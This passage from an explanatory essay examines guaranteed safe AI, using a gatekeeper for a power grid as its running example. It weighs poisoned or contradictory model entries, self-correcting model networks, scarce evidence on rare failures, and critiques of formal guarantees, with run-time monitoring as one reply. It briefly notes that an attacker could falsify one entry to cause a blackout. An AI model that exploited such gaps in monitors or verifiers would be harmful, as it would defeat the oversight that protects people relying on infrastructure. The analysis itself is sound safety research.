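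Hogan lists several defences. *Paraconsistent* reasoning uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't prove every statement. Other methods choose which sources to reason from by analysing the links between them. On the grid, the organisations could agree that the operator's entries about Line 7 override everyone else's. The gatekeeper could also refuse any action whose relevant entries conflict, but then anyone able to add an entry could block an action by contradicting someone else's.

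A careful lie may be harder to spot than a contradiction because it may not conflict with anything else in the model. Hogan notes that the chance of error grows with each step in a chain of inferences, and that dishonest publishers could exploit this. Someone who wanted to cause a blackout might need to falsify only one entry, and a public model would help them find it. Wang and colleagues warn that tests against random errors don't show how well a system would withstand an attacker who adapts to its defences.

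### Could the network correct itself?

Kaufmann and Leventov argue in *Gaia Network* that a large network of competing models would become more accurate over time and resist bad contributions. If users can filter out bad contributions, they argue, Bayesian updating will bring the network closer to the truth, because errors that matter will eventually conflict with observations. They add that if the network already contains a lot of accurate knowledge, filtering will take little effort, because users can compare new contributions with that knowledge.

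The network's records would be *append-only* (contributors could add to them but not delete or overwrite anything), so a flood of bad models would leave the good ones intact. Users could go back through the records, give less weight to poor sources and recalculate their conclusions. Kaufmann and Leventov even expect exposure to more bad models to make the network more robust, as exposure to germs strengthens an immune system. They call this argument heuristic and say the evidence so far is indirect.

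The argument is circular, so the network needs some trustworthy knowledge to start with. Suppose five organisations report the limit of Line 7. Three have copied "100 megawatts" from the same faulty manual, and two have tested the switch and found that the limit is 80. If the network judges sources by how well they agree, it will trust the three that are wrong. Judging them by past accuracy isn't a complete answer either, because a plant owner could make 1,000 accurate entries and lie only when there was a lot of money to gain.

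The argument also requires that nobody gives the truth a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a number that reflects how well it predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge that modellers routinely make this mistake without noticing, by choosing too simple a structure. A grid model with no place for unlisted loads implicitly gives the data centre a probability of zero. If the meter then reads 85 megawatts, the only explanations the model allows are that the meter is faulty or that the town is using more power than usual. Kaufmann and Leventov propose using further models to assess which models suit a situation, but somebody still has to think of the alternatives.

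Finally, the network needs feedback from outcomes. A farmer finds out fairly soon whether a prediction about the soil was right, but the first clear evidence of a gatekeeper's mistake may be a blackout. Correcting the records won't undo the shutdown the gatekeeper approved.

### Feedback on rare disasters

Direct evidence about rare events takes a very long time to collect. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of passing that test. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 million miles without a failure. For the grid, showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 shutdowns cause an overload would take about 3,000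 shutdowns without an overload, or 250 years at one shutdown a month.

Records from other grids could speed this up, but only if those grids were similar enough. The gatekeeper also limits what people can learn, because nobody finds out whether the actions it blocked would have been safe.

Near misses provide faster feedback because the operator can compare the model's predictions with meter readings every minute and find some errors before anything fails. But meter readings from ordinary days provide no evidence about what happens after the line disconnects.

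Dalrymple and colleagues describe how engineers can estimate the chance that redundant components all fail by testing each one separately and combining the results. If a hospital had two generators that each failed to start at most once in 100 attempts, and their failures were independent, both would fail at most once in 10,000. A few hundred tests of each generator could support this figure, whereas testing it directly would take tens of thousands. But if both generators drew from the same diesel tank, their failures would not be independent, because an empty tank would stop both.

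Good theory can also replace some of the missing experience. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That is encouraging for the physical parts of the grid. But bridge builders also learned from many collapses, and a gatekeeper is supposed to prevent comparable failures on the grid.

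Research on learned models hasn't filled this gap. Wang and colleagues find that studies comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy don't establish that the two match for rare hazards. Few studies trace a wrong prediction through to its consequences. Models written by people may fail in different ways, but evidence about rare events is just as scarce for them.

### Objections to guaranteed safety

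Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can make the chance of model error small enough. Ammann quotes Andrew Dickson, who argued in 2024 that the proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Among other examples, Dickson cites the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers formally verified the lander's onboard software. The verification covered bugs in the program but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson also objected that a model of the physical world needs detailed data about its starting conditions, and that this data is often unavailable.

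In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports using formal verification alongside other methods but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young goes further and argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental as well as practical limits.

Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact or complete, as long as its statements are true. The range of 40 to 60 megawatts for the town's night-time demand is a statement of this kind, and it requires much less data about the starting conditions than an exact forecast. One of Ammann's examples is a test of whether a virus can infect people. The test would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. Because the test is cautious,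 it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the demand for exact predictions, and it can make P(wrong) much smaller. But even a cautious range can be wrong, as when the 20-megawatt allowance for unlisted loads turned out to be too small.

Using several models can also help. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If the gatekeeper required two models to approve a shutdown, and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.01%. This protection would be weaker if the models shared mistakes, as AI systems that learned from similar data can.

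Run-time monitoring with a simple backup controller relies less on long-range predictions than the other replies do. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still return the system to safety, rather than prove that every future action of the main controller is safe. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. This would suit slow changes in the plant's output but would be less useful for a full shutdown, because Line 7 could disconnect long before the plant could restart.

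With monitoring, the limit on the risk becomes

P(harm) ≤ proved bound + P(wrong and monitoring fails to prevent harm)

If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and monitoring prevents harm in nine out of ten such cases, the limit falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. But the nine-in-ten figure has to come from tests, and a monitor that watches only Line 7 won't detect an empty diesel tank.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but adds that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the design, because the proof holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is still useful in case it is wrong.

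Ammann also limits the claim to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids, and excludes chatbots because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use narrow, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but justify its importance by the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect much of the infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might attack. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't make a general-purpose AI system safe when it messages the hospital.
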